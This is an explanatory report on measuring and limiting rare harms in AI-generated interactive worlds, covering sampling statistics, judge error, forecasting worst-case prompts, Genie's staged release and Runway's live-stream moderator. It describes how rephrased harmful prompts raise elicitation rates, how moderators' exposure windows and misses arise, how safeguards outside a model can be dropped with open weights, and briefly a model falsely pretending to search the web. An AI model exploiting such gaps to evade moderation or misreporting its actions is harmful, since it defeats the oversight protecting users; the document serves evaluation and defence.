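If the risk of harm is a constant 1 in 100,000 per minute, a million two-minute sessions will produce about 20 harmful ones, a million four-minute sessions about 40, and a million hour-long sessions about 600. Half a million four-minute sessions will also produce about 20, because their total playing time is the same as that of a million two-minute sessions. Reporting a rate per hour as well as a rate per session is therefore helpful.

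Drift makes long sessions riskier than a constant rate would predict. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100,000 in the first minute and doubles every minute. A million two-minute sessions then produce about 30 cases (10 + 20), and a million four-minute sessions produce about 150 (10 + 20 + 40 + 80), five times as many. A tester who measured only the first two minutes and assumed a constant risk would predict 60 cases for the four-minute sessions.

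Statisticians call the risk in each minute, given no harm so far, the hazard (h below). The chance of reaching the end of minute t without harm is:

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

The tester estimates the hazard in the third minute by dividing the number of sessions that first fail in that minute by the number that reach it without harm. Researchers already do this for chatbots. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) models when a chatbot under pressure first gives a wrong answer, and *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) estimates when a model that handles both images and text first gives an unsafe answer. Without the extra safety training used in *SaFeR-Steer*, the model's chance of still being safe fell below half within ten turns on some of the paper's test sets.

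This calculation assumes that users who leave early would have faced the same risk as those who stay. A child may quit a generated world just as it gets creepy. The data from later minutes then comes mostly from users who don't mind creepy content or who came looking for it.

### Making a rare action common

Suppose that ordinary players climb the wall behind the bakery with probability 0.001. In 1,000 simulated sessions, only about one would include the climb. With importance sampling, the tester makes the action common and then corrects for having done so. (Adaptive stress testing can suggest which actions to choose.) Here she sets the probability of climbing to 0.1 and runs 1,000 sessions, and 50 fail, all after the climb. Each failure gets a weight:

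weight = p(actions under the player model) ÷ p(actions in the test) = 0.001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.01

estimate = 50 × 0.01 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0005

That is 500 harmful sessions in a million. A simpler calculation gives the same rate: half of the roughly 100 test sessions that included the climb failed, and half of 0.001 is 0.0005. Without the adjustment, she would have needed about 100,000 sessions to see 50 failures. The frames don't affect the weight because the same world model generates them in both cases, so their probabilities cancel.

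The estimate is only as accurate as the figure of 0.001 for the share of players who climb the wall. If one player in a hundred climbs it, the true rate of harm is ten times the estimate, and the tester could not detect the error from the test results.

The method is also much less precise about harm that doesn't involve the climb. Sessions without it have a weight of 0.999 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11. If one of those roughly 900 sessions fails, the estimate jumps from 0.0005 to 0.0016, and the tester can't tell whether she has found a second problem or been unlucky. The estimate is even less precise if the test makes a common behaviour rare, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. If real players stand still for ten seconds in 30 percent of sessions, and restless simulated players do so in 0.3 percent, each failure after standing still has a weight of 100.

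In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) change the language model instead of the user. They adjust its internal activity so that harmful answers become more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original model. They also propose, but did not test, a version for whole conversations, where the weights depend only on the model's probabilities because the simulated user's cancel out. Using this method on a video world would require the probability of the generated frames under both models, which may be hard to get.

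A third method is to copy sessions partway through if they seem to be heading toward harm, without changing how the user or the model behaves. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users in the street follow the stranger round two corners. The tester copies each of those sessions 50 times at that point and lets every copy continue normally. If 30 of the 1,000 copies end with the user blocking the door, the estimate for that route is 20/1,000 × 30/1,000, or 0.0006.

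Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do this repeatedly while a language model writes, and drop some of the less promising beginnings to keep the total constant. They tested the method on a small story-writing model, using a prompt that led to a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000, as estimated from more than a million plain samples. With a budget of 14,336 samples, one of the better versions of the method averaged 1.25 in 100,000 over 40 runs. But the typical spread between runs was larger than the estimate, so the result of a single run could be far off.

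Copying sessions has an advantage when a policy changes. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of toxic and reused the samples they already had. Under the widest definition, two methods that had concentrated on the old definition, including Angell and colleagues', gave estimates about 60 percent too low, while the copying method's estimate was within 15 percent. Only the developer can use the copying method, as with other tests that copy sessions.

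### When the judge errs more often than the world

Rare harm is hard to count with a judge that makes mistakes. If 10 of a million sessions are harmful, and the judge catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless sessions, it will flag about 1,009 sessions. About 1,000 of those are false alarms, so the measured rate is about 100 times the true rate.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, deal with this problem at Pinterest, where they estimate every day what share of views go to prohibited content. They give a milder example, in which 0.1 percent of content breaks a policy and the judge wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. About half of its flags are then false. The general relation is:

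measured rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to AI judges:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, this correction gives the true rate of 1 in 100,000 if the tester knows the false-alarm rate exactly. If she knows only that it lies between 0.9 and 1.1 per 1,000, the corrected rate could be anything from below zero to 12 in 100,000. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If a judge catches 30 percent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 20 percent of harmless ones, the divisor is 0.1, which multiplies any error in the measured rate by ten.

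Having people review all 1,009 flagged sessions would be better, and would take about 17 hours if each session lasts one minute. This removes most of the false alarms but doesn't show how many harmful sessions the judge missed. To estimate that number, the tester can add sessions she knows to be harmful to those the judge screens and count how many it flags.

The bakery estimate has the same weakness. With this judge, she should expect about one false alarm among the 900 sessions without the climb. That would add about 0.001 to an estimate that should be 0.0005.

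### Forecasting from a small sample

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict from 900 prompts how likely the worst of 90,000 would be to produce harmful behaviour. They start from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour on a given try. Two prompts may both look safe after one try, even if one produces the behaviour once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion.

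The highest of these probabilities turned out to grow with the number of prompts in a fairly regular way. For example, say that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by that factor, the figures continue like this:

| Prompts as risky as this | Elicitation probability at least |
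|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10^−4 (0.01%) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^−3 (0.1%) |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 10^−2.25 (0.6%) |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 10^−1.69 (2%) |

Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores. They checked their forecasts against 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 percent of the forecasts for the worst prompt were that close. Their method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

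If a forecast can be off by a factor of ten, a predicted 2 percent could mean 0.2 percent or 20 percent. Such a forecast is still more useful than treating 900 clean results as proof of safety. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be computed directly from a language model. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as the real ones and that attackers don't adapt.

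In a generated world, the tester would replace each prompt with a starting prompt and a plan of action, and run each pair many times. Running 1,000 pairs 1,000 times each, at one minute per run, would produce nearly two years of video. More efficient sampling would help. Angell and colleagues used their more efficient sampling method to estimate the elicitation probabilities, and could forecast the worst risk in a set of 7,725 reworded questions fairly reliably by using 30 percent of them to predict the rest.

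### Replaying real users

Recording real people is the most direct way to get a realistic player model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. The researchers take a recent conversation, remove everything after one of the user's messages and have an unreleased model write the next reply. A judge then counts 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers repeat the count after release to check the forecast.

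OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of behaviour rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, and says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns of the model pretending to search the web while using the browser as a calculator, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, their forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. They beat that assumption on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and these larger changes are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

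The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test setup and the live product, rather than from changes in what users typed. A test that runs without the live product's filters, for example, may therefore give the wrong rate of harm even if it simulates players perfectly.

A developer of a generated world could replay a recorded session up to some point, then let a new model and a simulated player continue it. A developer without recordings would need data from elsewhere. Sheahan and Carroll used public chats from 2023 and 2024 instead of OpenAI's private ones, and their forecasts were within about a factor of three on average. For misbehaviour linked to tool use and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for other misbehaviour. Chat logs would presumably also be a poor basis for predicting where people walk in a generated world.

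The wording of typed changes can also matter. Angell and colleagues had an AI model rephrase harmful questions without trying to trick the model answering them. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia about once in a million tries, but it gave one to the worst of 25 rephrasings 19 percent of the time. The simulated customers that Zhou and colleagues tested differed from real people most in writing style. A player model could therefore make the same requests as real users but word them differently, and the estimated rate of harm could be off by several orders of magnitude.

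Player models usually treat users as independent, but users copy one another. A path with a probability of 1 in 10 million per session will probably not occur in a million sessions. If somebody posts the steps in a video, one session in 1,000 copies them, and half of those succeed, a million sessions will produce 500 cases. Sampling can't predict which video will become popular, but a tester can calculate the rate for several levels of copying, starting with paths that can be described in one sentence, such as asking Darth Vader for British slang.

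An update to the model makes the old estimate unreliable, partly because it can change what users do. For example, a player model built from Genie 3 sessions would have no probabilities for the changes users can type in Genie 4. Rates can also change without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more within a release than between consecutive releases, although OpenAI had changed the models' instructions during that time.

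### Four groups of users

One average rate can hide most of what a developer or a parent wants to know. These figures are invented:

| Users | Share of sessions | Harmful sessions per million in the group | Cases per million sessions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 10 | 8 |
| Curious | 15% | 100 | 15 |
| Young | 4% | 50 | 2 |
| Hostile | 1% | 20,000 | 200 |
| All | 100% | 225 | 225 |

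Hostile users account for 1 percent of the sessions and 89 percent of the cases. If their share of sessions grew to 2 percent, the overall rate of harm would nearly double, although the world would be no more dangerous for other users. A parent should look at the figure of 50, which the tester should calculate under the policy for children.

To estimate these rates, the tester should run the same number of sessions for each group, rather than dividing them in proportion to the groups' sizes. If she divided 10,000 sessions proportionally, only 400 would go to young users, and if none failed, the upper bound on their failure rate would be 7,500 per million. With 2,500 sessions for each group, and again no failures, it would be 1,200 per million. She can then weight each group's rate by its true share to get the overall rate. After launch, she can use one sample to estimate rates for many groups.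 Dobi and colleagues record where the views of each sampled item came from, so they can calculate separate rates by country or by part of the site without sampling again.

The groups need different player models, and some groups are harder to imitate than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated shoppers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated shoppers were least accurate at imitating speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Children may be even harder to imitate, and a model based on an adult's idea of a ten-year-old could miss what ten-year-olds actually type.

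A rate per session is not enough to describe the risk from hostile users, because they try again. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who learns from each failure will probably need fewer attempts. For hostile users, the tester should report how many attempts or hours a determined person needs to succeed.

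## What do developers test before release and check during play?

Once Tidepool's developer has estimated how often users will encounter harm, she can lower that rate by limiting who enters the world and what they can do there, or by checking sessions as they run and stopping the harmful ones. Google's release of Genie is a good public example of such limits, though Google may not have meant all of them as safety measures. The video company Runway has published a fairly detailed account of such checks.

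### Four releases of Genie

| Date | Who could use it | What a session allowed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Genie 3, for a small group of academics and creators | A few minutes, with typed events |
| January 2026 | Genie 3, for US subscribers to Google's top AI plan, aged 18 and over | 60 seconds, no typed events |
| October 2026 | Genie 4, for trusted testers | Typed changes, sound and talking characters |
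| November 2026 | Genie 4, for eligible subscribers to the top plan | The same, plus a community gallery |

Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote in their announcement of Genie 3 that its open-ended, real-time design raised new safety challenges. They said a small preview would let Google DeepMind gather feedback and learn more about the risks. Five months later, Google opened a more limited version to paying adults, in which users could not trigger events by typing and each world ended after a minute.

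That is a sensible order, since the number of harmful sessions depends on how many people play and what they can do. But Google didn't present the limits as safety measures. Rivas and colleagues list the 60-second cap among "known areas for improvement", alongside imperfect physics, and say only that typed events are not yet included. Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Rolls Out Project Genie to AI Ultra Subscribers* reports that DeepMind linked the cap to the cost of computing and the dedicated hardware each session needs.

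The cap reduced risk anyway, because a minute leaves little time for drift or for a long chain of events. However, a cap set because chips are expensive will probably be lifted when chips get cheaper, whether or not anyone has tested longer sessions. By November 2026, Genie 3 sessions could last three minutes.

The age limit is more clearly protective. Google Labs requires Project Genie users to be at least 18, and the price keeps many other people out. Google's evidence from real play therefore comes from adults who pay for its top plan, and before them from academics and creators, so it doesn't show what children would type.

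Google has also given users more inputs to combine. Project Genie accepted uploaded pictures from the start. Google then announced worlds that start from real Street View locations at its I/O developer conference, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*. It limits these to places in the US that comply with its Street View imagery policy. Suppose a user set the red coat session on the street where an ex-partner lives, and uploaded a picture of someone who looks like the ex-partner. The same six actions would then look like a rehearsal. Google's filters might block this, but testers would have to try uploads, real places and typed events together to find out.

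Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, and Google opened it to subscribers 22 days later. Google also introduced a gallery, according to the announcement quoted in らぼまる's *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026). A gallery can bring many visitors to one world. If the model generates that world afresh for each visitor, a reviewer who approves one run hasn't seen what the next visitor will get.

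Gangwar adds that Google plans to offer Genie 4 to early-access partners through its API, which lets other companies' software use the model. Those companies would have their own users and designs, so Google's experience with Project Genie might not apply to them.

### What Google says about its tests

Neither the August 2025 announcement nor the January 2026 one includes test results. The Genie 3 product page, Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*, repeats the statement about new challenges and adds no figures. Google usually publishes a model card, a short document on a model's uses, limits and safety work, but Genie doesn't appear to have a public one.

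Genie 4 builds on the Gemini Omni video model, so the closest substitute is Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026). The card describes automated and human evaluations during and after training, attacks by specialists outside the development team, automated attacks, and an ethics and safety review before release. It lists two main concerns, deliberate misuse and failures during harmless use. AI Dungeon had both problems. Some players sought prohibited scenes, and the game also failed during one player's harmless dragon ride.

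The card also says that Google is holding back one ability, changing what people say in an existing video, until it better understands the risks. It doesn't report how many tests Google ran, how many failed or how severe the failures were. It also doesn't mention interactive sessions. That is reasonable for a model that makes and edits videos, but readers can't learn from it how Genie 4 behaves after two minutes of walking and typing.

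Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the company's wider process, in which a forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases and Google expands products to new regions in phases. A team that attacks Google's models and products completed over 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images and video. This shows that Google makes a serious effort, but the number of exercises doesn't show how often the attacks succeeded. Google may well have tested whole Genie sessions, but to judge those tests, outsiders would need to know how long the sessions were, who or what chose the actions, and how many sessions broke the policy.

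After release, Google studies usage logs, user feedback and posts on social media. Creative Bloq's *Can Google's Project Genie really 'make Mario and Zelda games'* reports that when users made imitations of famous games in Project Genie, product manager Diego Rivas said Google was "monitoring closely". Google could also use the logs to build a player model.

### How Runway checks a live stream

Runway published its account in September 2026, before releasing the real-time models it was designed for, so the results come from the company's own tests. Its system has four steps, as McDowell explains:

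1. Runway checks what the user submits, whether text, a picture or a video. It also compares every input with databases of known child sexual abuse material, and a separate classifier looks for new material of that kind.
2. If the input passes, the model starts streaming video to the user. At the same time, the system sends frames from the stream to a moderation model.
3. If the moderation model finds a problem, the system halts the stream.
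4. Before the user can download or share the video, Runway checks it again as a whole, because a frame that seems fine by itself may be a problem in context.

The moderation model in the second step is CoPE-B, from the company Zentropi. It is fast because it uses only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time. A review takes less than half a second on average, or fewer than 12 frames at 24 frames per second.

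In Runway's tests, the first step blocked the most problematic content. Edge-case inputs were more likely to get through, and some produced glimpses of prohibited content, such as women's nipples, before the stream stopped. McDowell says in one place that such content may be visible for less than a second, and in another that the exposure window is less than half a second. The difference may come from what each figure includes, because the review is only one part of the delay:

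exposure window = wait for the next sampled frame + review time + time to stop the picture

Suppose the system samples a frame every half second, reviews it in half a second and takes a tenth of a second to stop the picture. If harmful content appears just before a sample, the user sees it for 0.6 seconds, or about 14 frames. If it appears just after one, the user sees it for 1.1 seconds, or about 26 frames. McDowell doesn't give the sampling rate or the stopping time. (The system should also blank the screen, since a frozen stream could leave the worst frame on display.)

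The average review time can also hide slow reviews. If 19 reviews in 20 take 0.3 seconds and the other takes three seconds, the average is still under half a second, but 72 frames go by during the slow review.

A developer could nearly eliminate the window by holding back the video until the review is finished, much as live television runs a few seconds late. Someone watching a film would hardly notice an extra half second, but in a generated world every key press would take that much longer to show its effect, making it very awkward to steer a car. One compromise would be to delay the video only after a user types a change, when users are more willing to wait.

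### Which harms need a memory

| What happens | Check on typed input | Check on single frames | What the moderator must remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user types a request for gore | Should catch it | Offers a second chance | Nothing |
| A user climbs the bakery wall and hate symbols fill the alley | Has nothing to read | Should catch it | Nothing |
| White and black frames alternate quickly | Has nothing to read | Misses it | Less than a second of video |
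| A stranger in a doorway says "I know where you live" | Has nothing to read | Can't hear it | The speech and the scene around it |
| A user follows the red coat home | Reads only about darkness and an empty street | Misses it | About a minute |
| A user torments a boy with the same full name in nine sessions | May pass each request | May flag only the spaghetti | A week of sessions |

Runway's fourth step could catch the red coat session because it checks the full video, but only after the user has blocked the stranger's door. That is too late to protect the user. The step still protects people who might receive the clip, which matters if the clip shows a real person. Many users of a generated world will never download anything, so the developer would need to run this check on every session.

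The developer could also run this check during play. Every ten seconds, the system could send a moderator the log of actions and eight frames from the past minute. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* uses the same number of frames to judge a whole clip. The check might end the pursuit when the lamps go out, before the user reaches the garden path. It would run six times a minute, compared with 120 times for a frame check that runs twice a second, so the developer could use a slower and more capable model.

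Gemini already follows Genie 4's scenes to keep complicated requests on track. Deutscher (2026), in *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model*, quotes Google as saying that Gemini also checks whether each planned step succeeded. A similar component could compare the scene with a content policy and intervene more gently than by halting the session, for example by bringing a neighbour out with a dog or letting the stranger get indoors. A separate model would be safer for this job, because otherwise one model would have to both fulfil a request and decide whether to block it.

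### Testing the moderator itself

McDowell reports the average review time but not how often the system misses prohibited content or stops harmless video. Tidepool's developer could measure both, along with the exposure window, by playing recorded sessions through her moderator at normal speed. Someone would first have to mark when the harmful content appears in each recording.

Suppose a developer tests a moderator on 200 harmful recordings. The moderator stops 180 of them after an average of 0.6 seconds and misses 20, in which the harmful content stays on screen for ten seconds. If she reported an exposure window of 0.6 seconds, she would leave out the misses, which account for about two thirds of the total exposure. The average over all 200 recordings is 1.54 seconds. She should report the misses separately, and give the slowest stopping times as well as the average.

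The choice of recordings matters too. If the input check blocks 95 of every 100 harmful requests, and the frame check, tested separately, also stops 95 of 100, then only one harmful request in 400 would get past both, provided their mistakes were independent. But the requests that pass the first check are mostly edge cases, and the second check may also be more likely to miss these. If it stops only three of every five of them, one harmful request in 50 gets through, eight times as many.

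She should therefore test the frame check on material that has already passed the input check. McDowell says Runway's human testers will concentrate on such edge cases. Testing a generated world also requires recordings in which nobody typed anything harmful, because a user who only walks around enters no text for the input check to examine after the opening prompt.

She can measure false stops by playing harmless sessions and counting the interruptions. At two checks a second, the moderator checks 360 frames in a three-minute session. If it wrongly flags one harmless frame in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent, it will interrupt about 3.5 percent of harmless sessions. Requiring two flagged frames in a row would prevent many of these stops but add half a second to the exposure window. She might accept that delay for cartoon gore but stop at the first flag for sexual images of children.

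The harmless recordings should include some that look harmful, such as spaghetti on a shirt, a game of hide-and-seek, or a user hurrying after a stranger to return a glove. Stopping a harmless session by mistake is more annoying in a generated world than in a video, because the user may not be able to return to the same place.

Complaints are a poor way to count mistaken blocks. Google asks people to send feedback if Project Genie blocks them unexpectedly, but its help page lists other reasons a world may fail to generate, such as too many users or an unsupported location. Someone who is blocked by mistake may assume the servers are busy and not report it.

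A false stop can also affect the user after the session. Runway, for example, automatically suspends users who repeatedly violate its policies. If the video model fills an alley with hate symbols unprompted, the system should stop the stream without recording a violation against the user. The test should therefore also check whether the system correctly identifies the source of the harmful content, which AI Dungeon's first filter sometimes got wrong.

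These results apply to only one pairing of world model and moderator. A new world model may depict blood in a style that the old moderator doesn't recognise, or produce speech that the moderator can't check at all. The developer should also repeat the timing test with as many simultaneous sessions as she expects at peak use, because each review takes longer when frames have to queue.

### Checks at other points

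The time a developer has for checks depends on the product. With World Labs' Marble, a developer can inspect the finished 3D scene without making a player wait. Latitude, unlike Runway, can finish its check before the user sees anything, because AI Dungeon readers will wait a second or two for a paragraph.

Epic needed Darth Vader to answer quickly, so it combined filters with a simple form of session memory. The game counts a player's attempts to make him break his instructions, and after enough attempts he leaves the player's squad. This count wouldn't have prevented his remark about Spanish, because that player hadn't tried to make him break his instructions.

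Roblox has more time to look for problems because older users try a new game before children can. This delay can reveal problems that build up over many sessions, which a half-second check cannot do, but older users are exposed to them first. A developer of a generated world could combine these approaches by delaying release to children, checking frames for sudden images, and running a slower check for pursuit or bullying.

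### When anyone can download the model

Everything so far assumes that a company runs the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. LingBot-World 2.0, which produced the hour-long session, has published weights.

Runway's input check, frame check and final check are separate programs around the video model. A person who runs downloaded weights at home can leave such programs out. No company then sees the stream, so none can halt it, keep a log, receive a report or suspend an account. If Google released Gemini Omni's weights, users could also leave out the production filters named on its model card, which run outside the model, and might be able to leave out the watermark.

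Safeguards built into a model still work when someone first downloads it. Runway filters its training data and then trains its models to avoid certain harmful content. A model trained on little gore will probably generate it badly. But someone who has the weights can train the model further on the content the developer filtered out, and the developer can't prevent it.

A company that uses open weights can still add protections to its own service. Tidepool's developer could build her app on a downloaded world model and run every check described here. She could also build the moderator from downloaded weights, as Zentropi did when it based CoPE-B on Gemma 4, one of Google's open models. These checks would protect her users while they used her app, but not if they ran the same world model themselves.

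Outside testers also gain a lot from open weights. They can fix the seed, save a session halfway through and continue it in 50 copies. With Genie, only Google can do this. They can then publish how often the alley fills with hate symbols without waiting for the developer to release a figure. The developer can correct the fault in the next version, but people who already have the old version can keep using it.
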